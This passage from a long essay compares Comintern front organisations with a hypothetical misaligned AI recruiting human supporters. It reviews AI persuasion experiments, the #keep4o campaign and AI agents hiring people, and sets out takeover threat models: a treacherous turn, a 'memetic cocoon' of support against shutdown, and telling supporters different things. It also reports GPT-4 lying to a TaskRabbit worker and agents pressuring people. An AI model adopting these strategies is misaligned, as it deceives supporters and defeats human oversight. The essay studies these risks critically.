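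Defectors also influence each other. Suppose that 40 of the 100 allies would leave on their own, and that every two departures lead, on average, to one more. The first 40 lead 20 others to leave, those 20 lead another 10, and so on until about 80 have left. Each resignation makes leaving less lonely for the next person and gives doubtful members evidence that their doubts are reasonable.

The same influence keeps people in while their friends are staying, so a person's chance of defection, d, is not really fixed. A party could lose a tenth of its members in one crisis and most of them in another, so averages from past reversals would be a poor guide to the next one.

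A principal can limit these losses by running a separate front for each cause. A reversal on fascism may not bother someone who joined to feed famine victims, as long as she does not know that the same people run both committees.

### Choosing the moment

The model treats a reversal as a chance event, but the principal decides when it happens. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyzed situations in which one person has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by providing accurate information or useful services. Sometimes they can then gain by exploiting that reputation.

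*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models when a spy should act on intercepted messages. In each period, a target learns which of two equally likely conditions holds and sends a message about it to his own side. The spy may or may not be able to read the message. She wants her action to match the true condition, while the target wants it not to. A spy who cannot read the messages always chooses the midpoint between the two possible actions, so if she ever chooses anything else, the target knows that she can read them.

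The target can protect himself by sending false messages, but each one lowers his payoff by c. While he is suspicious, he sometimes sends them. Each time the spy does nothing, the target becomes less suspicious and more honest, which makes his messages more tempting to use. Once he believes the chance that she is listening is c or less, he is completely honest, and a listening spy is certain to strike. After the strike, he never again trusts his messages to be private, and she does only slightly better than if she could not read them.

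Unlike this target, who knows the spy is his enemy, a front's members think the principal is their friend, if they know about it at all. But their trust grows in a similar way. After the principal has kept faith for four years, they are more willing to lend their names and defend the leadership against its critics, so the principal can gain more from a sudden reversal. A long record of keeping faith is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a principal waiting for a good enough opportunity could have the same record as one that meant to keep faith forever.

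### Why sincere allies restrain a principal

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will keep its promises if no court can enforce them. In their model, customers cannot check a product's quality before buying it, and managers care only about money. If the firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and stop buying.

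Even this threat may not keep the firm honest. Under ordinary competition, the price only just covers the cost of good quality, so the firm expects no profit from future sales and loses nothing by cheating. It stays honest only if the price is high enough that the present value of the future profit it would lose is greater than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler therefore see high prices as a way for customers to pay for honesty.

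Sincere allies also give a principal something to lose by reversing. Suppose a principal has a hundred cause-committed allies and is considering a single reversal, expecting never to need another. Each ally is worth 10 per period for as long as she stays, or 100 in total. If the principal reverses, it loses sixty of them. Each one who leaves does damage of 100 and takes away future work worth 90 today, so the principal loses 11,400. The same calculation gives a loss of 1,450 for a hundred organization-committed members and 470 for a hundred paid helpers.

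A principal that relies on idealists should therefore refuse any reversal worth less than 11,400 to it, while one that relies on employees would betray the cause for 500. The qualities that make allies committed to the cause risky also give the principal a selfish reason to keep serving it, so outsiders who care about the cause might reasonably prefer a front of stubborn idealists to one of professionals.

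Economists find the same restraint in ordinary organizations. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a principal who sets the best bonus expects to gain (π + θ)²/4, where π and θ are again the values of success to the principal and the worker. In the earlier example, with a π of 0.8 and a θ of 0.4, the expected gain is 0.36. A new policy that raised π to 1 but destroyed the worker's interest, reducing θ to 0, would lower the gain to 0.25, so the principal should reject it even though each success would be worth more. The policy would benefit the principal only if it raised π above 1.2. If the worker had never cared about the mission, any increase in π would benefit the principal.

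Besley and Ghatak also considered a mission that lies somewhere between what the principal wants and what the worker wants. In a simple example where the two can agree on the mission in advance, the principal does best by meeting the worker exactly halfway. If they cannot agree in advance, the principal hires the worker and then pursues the mission it prefers. People who expect this may refuse to join, which is one reason a charity might appoint trustees to protect its purpose. *Ex Ante Incentives and Ex Post Flexibility*, a theoretical paper on organizations, similarly argues that rules that make change harder can be worth having, because freedom to change course later may reduce members' effort now.

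A hidden principal avoids part of this bargain. An unwitting ally does not know that anyone can change the mission, so she works as hard as if it were fixed, and the principal gets her effort without giving up its freedom to change the mission. She also cannot threaten to leave if Moscow changes its mind, or demand trustees who could stop it. Her only protection is that the principal might work out for itself what it would lose if she left. If it misjudges her or does not think about her, she does not restrain it at all.

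The restraint can also weaken over time. If the principal turns its idealists into loyal members through years of meetings and friendships, its loss from a reversal falls from 114 per person toward 14.5.

### Why Moscow reversed anyway

The Soviet leadership had far more at stake in August 1939 than its foreign supporters. Germany was about to attack Poland, which lay between the two countries, and Soviet troops were fighting the Japanese on the Mongolian border. Moscow had been negotiating with Britain and France since April. A telegram published by the U.S. State Department reports that Moscow's minimum terms included a mutual defense pact among the three countries. Those talks had stalled, and Germany was offering a quick agreement. According to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, a guide to German diplomatic papers, the German foreign minister told his ambassador in Moscow on 18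 August to stress that war might begin any day and to offer a protocol on spheres of influence. The next day Molotov produced a draft treaty.

Molotov defended the decision in these terms. In his speech of 31 August, he said the talks with Britain and France had reached an impasse and the government's duty was to think of the interests of the Soviet people. In remarks published as *Molotov on the Meaning of the Soviet-German Pact*, he answered people who asked how a socialist state could improve relations with a fascist one. He said the pact concerned relations between two states and implied nothing about Germany's internal regime.

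A speech justifying a treaty is poor evidence of why a government signed it, but Stalin said much the same in private a week later. Dimitrov recorded him saying that Moscow had preferred an agreement with the "so-called democratic countries", but that the British and French had wanted the Russians as unpaid farmhands. Stalin also thought that Communists in power, unlike those in opposition, controlled their own country and could play one side against the other. He saw no harm in extending socialism to new territory if Poland collapsed. These remarks suggest ambition as well as fear, and historians still disagree about how much Stalin had wanted the Western alliance.

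By comparison, Stalin seems to have paid little attention to the foreign parties. In April 1939 Dimitrov asked for his opinion on some French questions. Stalin said he was very busy, told Dimitrov to settle them himself, and joked that the Soviet party was only a section of the Comintern. Dimitrov's record of the September conversation contains nothing about supporters who might leave.

The supporters were also worth less to Moscow by then. Much of their usefulness had come from pressing Western governments to ally against Hitler, and Moscow had just given up on that alliance. An anti-fascist who stayed in a front and kept campaigning for the alliance would now be working against Soviet policy. The formula, however, assumes that an ally's influence is worth the same after a reversal as before. If her influence is no longer worth anything to the principal, the only loss from her defection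 is the damage she does. In the example, this reduces the loss from a reversal from 114 to 60 for each cause-committed ally. The principal also keeps some allies whom it might have expected to lose. The barrister D. N. Pritt, for instance, commended Molotov's speeches to a wide public when they appeared as a book in 1940.

Security explains the pact better than it explains the new line. Moscow could have signed the treaty and let foreign Communists go on opposing Hitler, as they did for about two weeks. Molotov's distinction between foreign relations and a country's internal regime would have justified this quite well. Stalin went further because he wanted the two sides to weaken each other, and British and French Communists who supported the war were helping one of them. That was a much smaller benefit than avoiding war with Germany, and it was the new line that finally drove away sympathizers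 such as Gollancz.

Stalin did consider ordinary followers when he chose his words. That October, while correcting an article by Dimitrov, he warned against issuing every slogan at once and said slogans had to be understandable and acceptable to the masses. He said calling for peace through the destruction of capitalism would only isolate the parties.

Stalin could also let a party take a different position from the Soviet state when that suited him. In January 1941, while the pact was still in force, Dimitrov proposed that the Bulgarian Communists openly oppose the entry of German troops into Bulgaria. Stalin telephoned to agree, and said that the party should act on its own behalf, "not as the Soviet Union's auxiliary". The Soviet government also objected to German troops in Bulgaria, so he gave up very little by letting the Bulgarian Communists oppose fascism again.

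## What is known about people who act for AI systems

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published evidence that an AI system has secretly recruited people into a movement of its own. But people have given money after an AI asked them to, campaigned to keep a chatbot they liked and posted texts their chatbots had written, and workers have taken errands from AI agents. (An *AI agent* can carry out a task over many steps, such as searching, sending messages and making payments, with little supervision.) These people resemble some of the allies a hidden principal would want, although in nearly every case where anyone can tell who chose the aim, it was a researcher, a customer or the helpers themselves.

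### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to win them over, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

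The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win a £1,000 prize. Another group was made up of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
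|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

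The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at spotting false claims.

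These results cast some doubt on the idea that belief gives a speaker an advantage. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and differences in such wording did not explain their lead. In the Munich experiment on self-deception, employers seemed to pick up a candidate's confidence from the face or voice, but a text chat has neither. Nobody had told participants that the speaker was a machine, so they also had no reason to discount it as one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

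A principal with access to such a system might therefore not need sincere allies to argue with strangers by text. But the experiments did not compare the AI with a friend, a colleague or a well-known public figure, and they did not test spoken persuasion. Willi Münzenberg recruited sponsors because audiences already knew and trusted them, and that advantage remains untested.

The fourth experiment tested fundraising. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar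 medium, though, and it's much easier to give away pennies from a bonus than to set up a monthly payment.

Most of the effect on attitudes later wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, having talked to the AI or a canvasser no longer made a detectable difference to how much they gave.

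The experiments show that an AI can get a small favor from a stranger on the day it asks, but not that it can produce a committed supporter. No participant joined an organization, gave up evenings for a cause, kept a secret or had to decide what to do when the persuader changed its position. Repeated conversations might have more lasting effects, but the experiments did not test them.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

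The clearest examples of lasting attachment come from users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and used as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people liked its warm and agreeable manner, though in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, most users lost access. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers.

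Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from those first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments on the same change, also quotes people who mourned GPT-4o and others whose complaint was that the new model reasoned worse.

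Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 percent made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the rest. The proportion rose to 51.6 percent among posts that used words such as "forced", but only 31 posts did. Someone who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights, so the wording can't show whether the feeling of being forced or the concern about rights came first.

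OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous summer because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. This time it did not reverse its decision, although the campaign's posts peaked around the February retirement.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, followed closely by the demand for access, and hardly anyone asked for compensation.

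Wu's percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and so far Wu has reported checking only how reasons were coded, using 200 posts and one human coder. Each account posted almost ten times on average, so a very active minority could have written a large share of the posts.

The campaigners were a small share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure excludes anyone who would have chosen the model but did not pay for a subscription.

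*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of whether later models really were colder, cites one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead people to oppose its removal. This could happen without the model having any plan to defend itself. Developers reward a model for answers that people like, people become fond of it, and some of them defend it. Lai and Wu examined public posts, not private conversations with GPT-4o, so their studies can't show whether the model encouraged anyone to campaign.

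The campaign was open about what it wanted. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), its organizers described themselves as a global coalition of users and developers and called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". It is less clear whether they were acting for GPT-4o or for themselves, since a user might want the model back for her own benefit. About 12 percent of the posts that made demands raised questions of rights and welfare, but Wu's category combines the rights of humans and of AI systems.

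They were mostly angry at OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff had written on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." People who felt that the company had ignored them could easily take this as contempt, and the layoff study suggests that the most committed would resent it most. Some of these users had paid OpenAI for years, but they were loyal to 4o rather than to the company.

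### Replika in 2023

Users of Replika, an app for creating an AI companion, had gone through something similar in February 2023, when its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and faces but began rejecting advances they had accepted before. Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues (2024), whose study Lai summarizes, found that users treated the change as the death of their companion and expressed grief and a sense of betrayal. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

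Luka's change looked more like a reversal than the loss of GPT-4o did, because the same companion suddenly behaved differently. But a user who thinks her companion has died, or that someone has altered it against its will, has little reason to blame it. She can blame the company and stay loyal to the companion she remembers. Because Luka and OpenAI made these changes, neither case shows how people would react if an AI system won their support by backing a cause and then dropped that cause of its own accord.

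The two groups also had different options. Luka could restore a setting, while GPT-4o's users needed OpenAI to keep running a particular model. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in 2023, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Lai found few such plans among GPT-4o's defenders, and only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. In Albert Hirschman's terms, people who believed their companion existed only inside GPT-4o could not exit and take it with them, so they were left with voice, or protest.

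### People who posted for their chatbots

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described people who defended a model and also posted texts their chatbots had written, often in the voice of a persona that claimed to have awakened. Lopez called these *spiral personas*, because mystical ideas about spirals recurred in many of their texts, and called a person and persona working together a *dyad*. Some users shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others saved "spores", collections of instructions and old conversations that could be used to restore a particular persona.

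The evidence comes from about a year of public posts and other online material that Lopez read and sorted. The strongest predictors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or a past brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play did not appear to matter, which surprised Lopez. The people ranged from teenagers to grandmothers and included successful software developers. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* also reports finding people who posted on behalf of AIs in a search of hundreds or more Reddit accounts. It shares Lopez's term and general method, so it is only weak independent confirmation of Lopez's account.

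Lopez thought most of these people took the ideas at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful about them. In a reply to readers, Lopez attributed their efforts partly to altruism and partly to an inflated sense of importance that the chatbots had encouraged. A user who believes she is among the first to know that a new era is beginning has a reason to spend her evenings posting without pay. If we judge sincerity by what people sacrifice for a belief, some of these users were probably sincere.

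Several writers accept that Lopez found something real but question the interpretation. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the fieldwork and disputes two of the essay's main claims. *Persona Parasitology* says the parasite label is so far mostly descriptive, and asks what the comparison would predict. Biologists know a good deal about how parasites spread and how much they harm their hosts, but the comparison with chatbots fails in important respects. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues that the term is too narrow and should also cover systems that use people merely as a means to a machine's goals.

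Public posts also cannot show how common strange accounts are, because a researcher who searches for them does not learn how many people had similar conversations and posted nothing. The list of predictors has the same weakness, because Lopez did not compare these users with a matched group who never posted for a chatbot. A reader also cannot tell from a post how much of it the user asked for. A person who spends weeks asking a chatbot about its hidden soul will get texts about one, and may publish them because he enjoys them or because other people in the forum do the same.

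A persona can also spread without anyone intending it to. If some prompts produce texts that people like to share, those prompts will become more common, as chain letters do when readers copy them. Lopez seems right that users' consent and good motives don't settle whether a persona behaves like a parasite, but this also means that calling a persona parasitic is not evidence that it has a secret aim. The users knew they were posting for a chatbot, and many said so. Lopez's account is useful evidence that some people will do unpaid work for something they believe is a conscious AI, but not that an AI is coordinating them.

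### Hiring people through a website

An AI that cannot win someone's devotion could pay them instead. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher operated the browser, but the worker was a real person who did not know they were helping an AI.

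In early February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a business devoted entirely to this kind of hiring. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. AI agents can search the listings and post tasks such as taking photographs, making deliveries or attending events.

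The site attracted far more publicity than work. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and that only 13 percent of users had connected the digital wallet needed to get paid. Liteplo's profile in *RentAHuman*, a page in the startup investor Y Combinator's directory, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. If both figures are right, the company was taking in four cents a month per user. A journalist tried the site for two days and made nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

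Many of the employers were not AI agents either. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people also post requests, and that some of the sillier ones probably exist to create excitement about AI. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 paid tasks on the site and found that 99 of them, about a third, came through the software connections that agents use. Agents may have posted only some of those 99, since a person can use the same connections with an ordinary script.

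An agent that posts a task may also just be passing on its user's wishes. One agent posted a listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at a private club in Barcelona at half past seven that evening. Whoever took the job would technically have been working for an AI, though the errand was for its user.

Mehta and Deshkumar identified six kinds of abuse among the tasks, including fraud with credentials and impersonation. People can commit both without a misaligned AI, and a worker who never meets the client may be unable to tell who wants the job done. A human criminal could easily be secretly directing the AI that hires the worker.

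The law does not settle who the employer is. As JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains, an AI agent has no legal identity and cannot enter a contract. The worker's contract must therefore be with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform, and a worker who isn't paid may have to find out which.

### Workers who don't know what a task is for

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what would happen if the task were part of a crime. The paper deals mainly with English law, and its central cases are imagined. In one, a user asks an agent for help with a terrorist attack. The agent has different people buy fertilizer, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a sporting event will take place and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and no single worker could easily guess the plan.

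English law already calls such a worker an *innocent agent*, someone who carries out part of a crime without knowing it. The law treats the person who arranged the crime as the one who committed it. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

The rule works less well when software arranges the crime. A user who asks for a robbery is clearly responsible, but Krook imagines another who tells an agent to make a lot of money and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent cannot legally have a guilty mind. Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds the party clearly liable in only one of the twenty combinations. Five of those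 combinations involve the AI agent, which current law could never convict, so the count slightly overstates the gap in liability.

The worker's own liability depends on what he knew. If the agent told him that its user wanted to rob a bank, he could be guilty too. If he suspected it and chose not to ask, a court might treat his willful ignorance as knowledge. He therefore has a legal reason to ask questions, and someone who wants to use him has a reason to split the work into tasks so small that he doesn't think to ask any.

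Krook notes that if the user stays anonymous, the police may be able to identify only the worker and may be tempted to hold him responsible. They would also want his messages, which might show whether the agent followed its user's instructions or went beyond them. So even a worker who knew nothing about the crime could provide useful evidence against the people or the system behind it.

Krook's real cases mostly involve people with their own plans. Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told his Replika companion in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot said it was impressed, and it encouraged him. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook places the arrest at Buckingham Palace), and the judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had played a part. The plan was Chail's own, but his case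 shows that an AI can strengthen someone's commitment to a dangerous aim.

Agents have also tried to pressure people who had not agreed to help them. In February 2026 a programmer reported that an agent had published a "personalized hit piece" about him after he rejected code it had submitted. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in a separate incident had pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

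## Whether a deceptive AI would face the same tradeoff

Since nobody has documented an AI system secretly building a movement, the comparison with the Comintern has to rest on an argument. It has five premises:

1. A misaligned AI needs people to help it.
2. It wins their help through a cause they value.
3. Its own aims differ from the cause.
4. At some point it has to act against the cause.
5. It still needs its helpers when it does.

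If all five hold, the AI is in roughly Stalin's position in September 1939. Everyone who joined for the cause gets the same reason to leave at the same time, and some of them know things that could hurt the AI. If even one of the five is false, the people it recruits are much less of a threat to it.

### What an AI would need people for

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI acting against human wishes would have to rely on people for physical work until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans. It would also depend on human industry for energy and hardware. This argument is reasoning about future systems rather than an empirical finding.

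Forecasters disagree widely about how long the dependence would last. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thought it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AI systems could survive and grow even if every human died. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gave this less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. Lee doubts that robots will soon have good enough hands or last long enough between repairs, and he thinks factories depend on knowledge that workers have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines. Cotra replied that companies can profit by training AI systems on this knowledge.

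They also disagreed about how many people an AI civilization would need in the meantime. Cotra suggested that it might need only thousands, to do odd physical jobs that robots could not manage. Lee thought tens of millions was more likely, because work such as mining and cable repair is scattered across the world.

Most of the people in Lee's figure would be employees rather than allies, so it gives an AI a weaker reason to stay loyal to people than it seems to. A miner in Chile can supply a chip factory without having any opinion about AI, just as American firms sold machinery to the Soviet Union in the 1930s without their workers becoming Communists. An AI would need allies mainly for things that wages can't easily buy, above all permission to keep running.

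A deceptive AI might need very few human collaborators. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, it can be enough to influence the leaders. A dictator might further an AI's aims in exchange for technological or political advantages. He would be a cynical collaborator, recruited without any cover cause that the AI could later betray. But the AI would risk losing him to anyone who could threaten or offer him more, as Soviet intelligence lost Boris Morros to the FBI.

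The tradeoff therefore applies best to an AI that needs broad public support, perhaps because voters or a company's own staff could have it switched off.

### Aims that may not collide

It is uncertain whether AI systems will develop hidden aims of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The paper also notes that such a system would not have to be conscious, since training can produce strategic behavior without conscious strategizing.

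Different aims also don't guarantee a betrayal. The Soviet leadership and the Hollywood Anti-Nazi League wanted much the same thing from 1936 until 1939. Bengio and colleagues list changes that would help an AI gain power, including more data centers, less regulation of AI and advances in robotics. Many people already want these things for other reasons. An AI that recruited supporters by backing such a cause could keep backing it for as long as it needed them, and they would never see a reversal.

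Stalin's cover cause, anti-fascism, attracted recruits partly because it meant resisting Germany, and in 1939 he wanted them to stop. An AI could try to choose a cause it would not have to abandon, but its choice might be limited, because people are unlikely to volunteer their time to support data centers as readily as they did to support Republican Spain.

### Waiting until helpers no longer matter

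The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when an AI stops hiding its aims the *treacherous turn*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains the idea through King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how well each daughter professes to love him. Two of them flatter him, then turn on him once they have the land. An AI whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a similar reason to appear aligned, because they could modify it or shut it down if they found out. It would do best to keep hiding its aims until they could no longer stop it.

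A misaligned AI might be able to wait until it no longer needs its supporters, which is a serious problem for the parallel. Lear's daughters no longer needed him when they turned on him, whereas Stalin changed the line while he still wanted to use the British and French parties. If the AI can wait, former supporters may denounce it as angrily as Gollancz denounced the Communists, but their denunciations will make no difference.

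There is little direct evidence of such turns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce one in a simple simulated environment. The researchers included a stand-in for a human observer and trained agents with rewards that favored a turn. No agent developed the behavior in ordinary training, although the researchers could easily build it in by tampering with the training data or having the agent imitate examples. Simple agents might fail to discover a strategy that a more capable system would find, so the negative result is weak evidence about systems that can plan in words.

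An AI might also be unable to wait. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system facing shutdown or replacement might accept a greater risk of discovery. Companies replace models quickly. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, which is about eight times as long as GPT-4o lasted as ChatGPT's default. On Lee's median forecast, a system would have to wait about forty times as long as GPT-4o lasted.

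A deceptive AI could leave the job to its successors if they shared its aims, but the online essay *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that they would. If a developer failed to give an AI the aims it intended, the AI may be no better at passing its own aims on to the next model. An AI that cares about its own survival would gain nothing from a successor in any case. The essay proposes that people offer such systems something they want in return for cooperation. This could work only if the AI wanted something people could provide without giving up much, and believed the offer was honest.

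Acting early also may not require a reversal. An AI facing retirement could ask the people who like it to object, and they would be defending what they had supported all along. A real reversal would occur only if the AI needed something its supporters oppose. Suppose it has helped a group of patients campaign for research into their disease, and then wants the group to fight a safety law that most members favor. Members who joined for the research would have good reason to ask where the new policy came from. That case closely resembles 1939, but it arises only if the AI both has to act urgently and wants something that conflicts with its supporters' aims.

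### Many private lines

Communist parties had to state their line in public so that thousands of members could follow it, and anyone could compare the old line with the new one. An AI that talks to people one at a time could tell a trade unionist one thing and a businessman another, and neither would see a contradiction.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 online essay, develops this possibility. It imagines an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but cannot seize physical infrastructure without seriously risking detection and shutdown. The AI cannot simply escape because it depends on a few large data centers. According to the essay, the AI's best strategy would be to build so much support that switching it off would be politically very difficult, and to pursue its real aims only later. The "cocoon" is the protection this support provides.

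The followers would range "from true believer to opportunist". Some would revere the AI. Others would see the reverence as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership, and a few would privately conclude that the AI was going to win and that they had better help it. Those who thought they understood more would also have a reason not to tell the rest. Gabriel Almond described a very similar pattern in Communist parties, where new recruits took literally what the inner circle treated as tactics.

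The essay is a speculative scenario that its author calls very uncertain. It requires a long period in which AI can sway populations but can't take power directly. It also works best if one system is far ahead of the others, because a rival with a quicker route to power would probably use it first. The author rated the world 2 out of 10 on that condition, but admits the scale is subjective. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were persuasive enough to make the idea less far-fetched, but a cocoon would need much longer-lasting support than those systems produced.

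The author expects the AI to need human consent only for a while, and its followers to be harmless by the time it turns on them. The author therefore avoids the tradeoff by assuming that the AI can wait.

An AI that tells people different things also risks being caught, because supporters talk to one another and written messages are easy to save and compare. The users who wanted GPT-4o back found each other within days. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the idea, quotes a related argument that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. He thought it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to learn human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". A system that could not keep up the pretense would reveal its aims early, without any planned reversal. Some writers call this a *sordid stumble*.

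Goertzel's argument is weaker for systems with far better memory than a human liar. According to the same page, a stumble is also less likely if many kinds of training reward general ability, because the system may become good at deception before it learns to share human values. Chatbots also already give people different answers, often because people ask different questions. Two supporters who discovered a discrepancy might dismiss it, whereas two Communists who received contradictory instructions from Moscow would have known something was wrong.

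When supporters do uncover the deception, their experience may be more like Stephen Spender's in 1967 than an anti-fascist's in 1939, because they would learn that someone had lied to them, not that the cause had changed. But while Spender could go on working for aims that the CIA shared, supporters of a misaligned AI might find that it had never shared their aims, which would give them a stronger reason to fight it.

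Other people and other AI systems can investigate too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents acquire resources through a legal entity called an A-corp, so that courts could see and confiscate those resources. If one A-corp turned against people, others might help stop it, assuming they wanted to. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems might instead collude when they could achieve their goals more easily at people's expense, and copies of the same system would probably share the same goals. Bengio and colleagues also worry that tests for deception could favor systems that are better at hiding it. People who quarrel among themselves are also easier to defeat. Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) presents a formal model of resistance to AI that replaces workers. In the model, a movement facing a strong enough opponent has its best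 chance when it is completely united.

### Supporters of the AI itself

Some supporters might care more about the AI than about any cause it promoted. They would resemble the Communists who stayed through the pact because they were committed to the organization, but they would be attached to a companion or adviser rather than to a party full of friends.

In 1939 Communists relied on spouses, comrades and party meetings to make sense of the Nazi-Soviet pact. An AI could answer each supporter's objections in private the same evening, and its explanation might be the only one she heard. This might keep even some supporters who cared only about the cause from leaving.

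But a private attachment could be fragile. A Communist who doubted Stalin still had his party branch and his friends to keep him in the party, while a person attached to one chatbot might have no such ties to keep her if it began to seem unfamiliar. However, if people are used to blaming the company for such changes, as Replika's users could, they may not recognize a change that the AI made for its own reasons.

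As in 1956, supporters who had stayed through a change of policy might leave after an attack on the supporters themselves. Someone who had forgiven an AI for abandoning a cause might be less forgiving if she learned that it had used her or harmed a friend. Nobody has tested this with people who are attached to AI systems.

### Allies whom machines can replace

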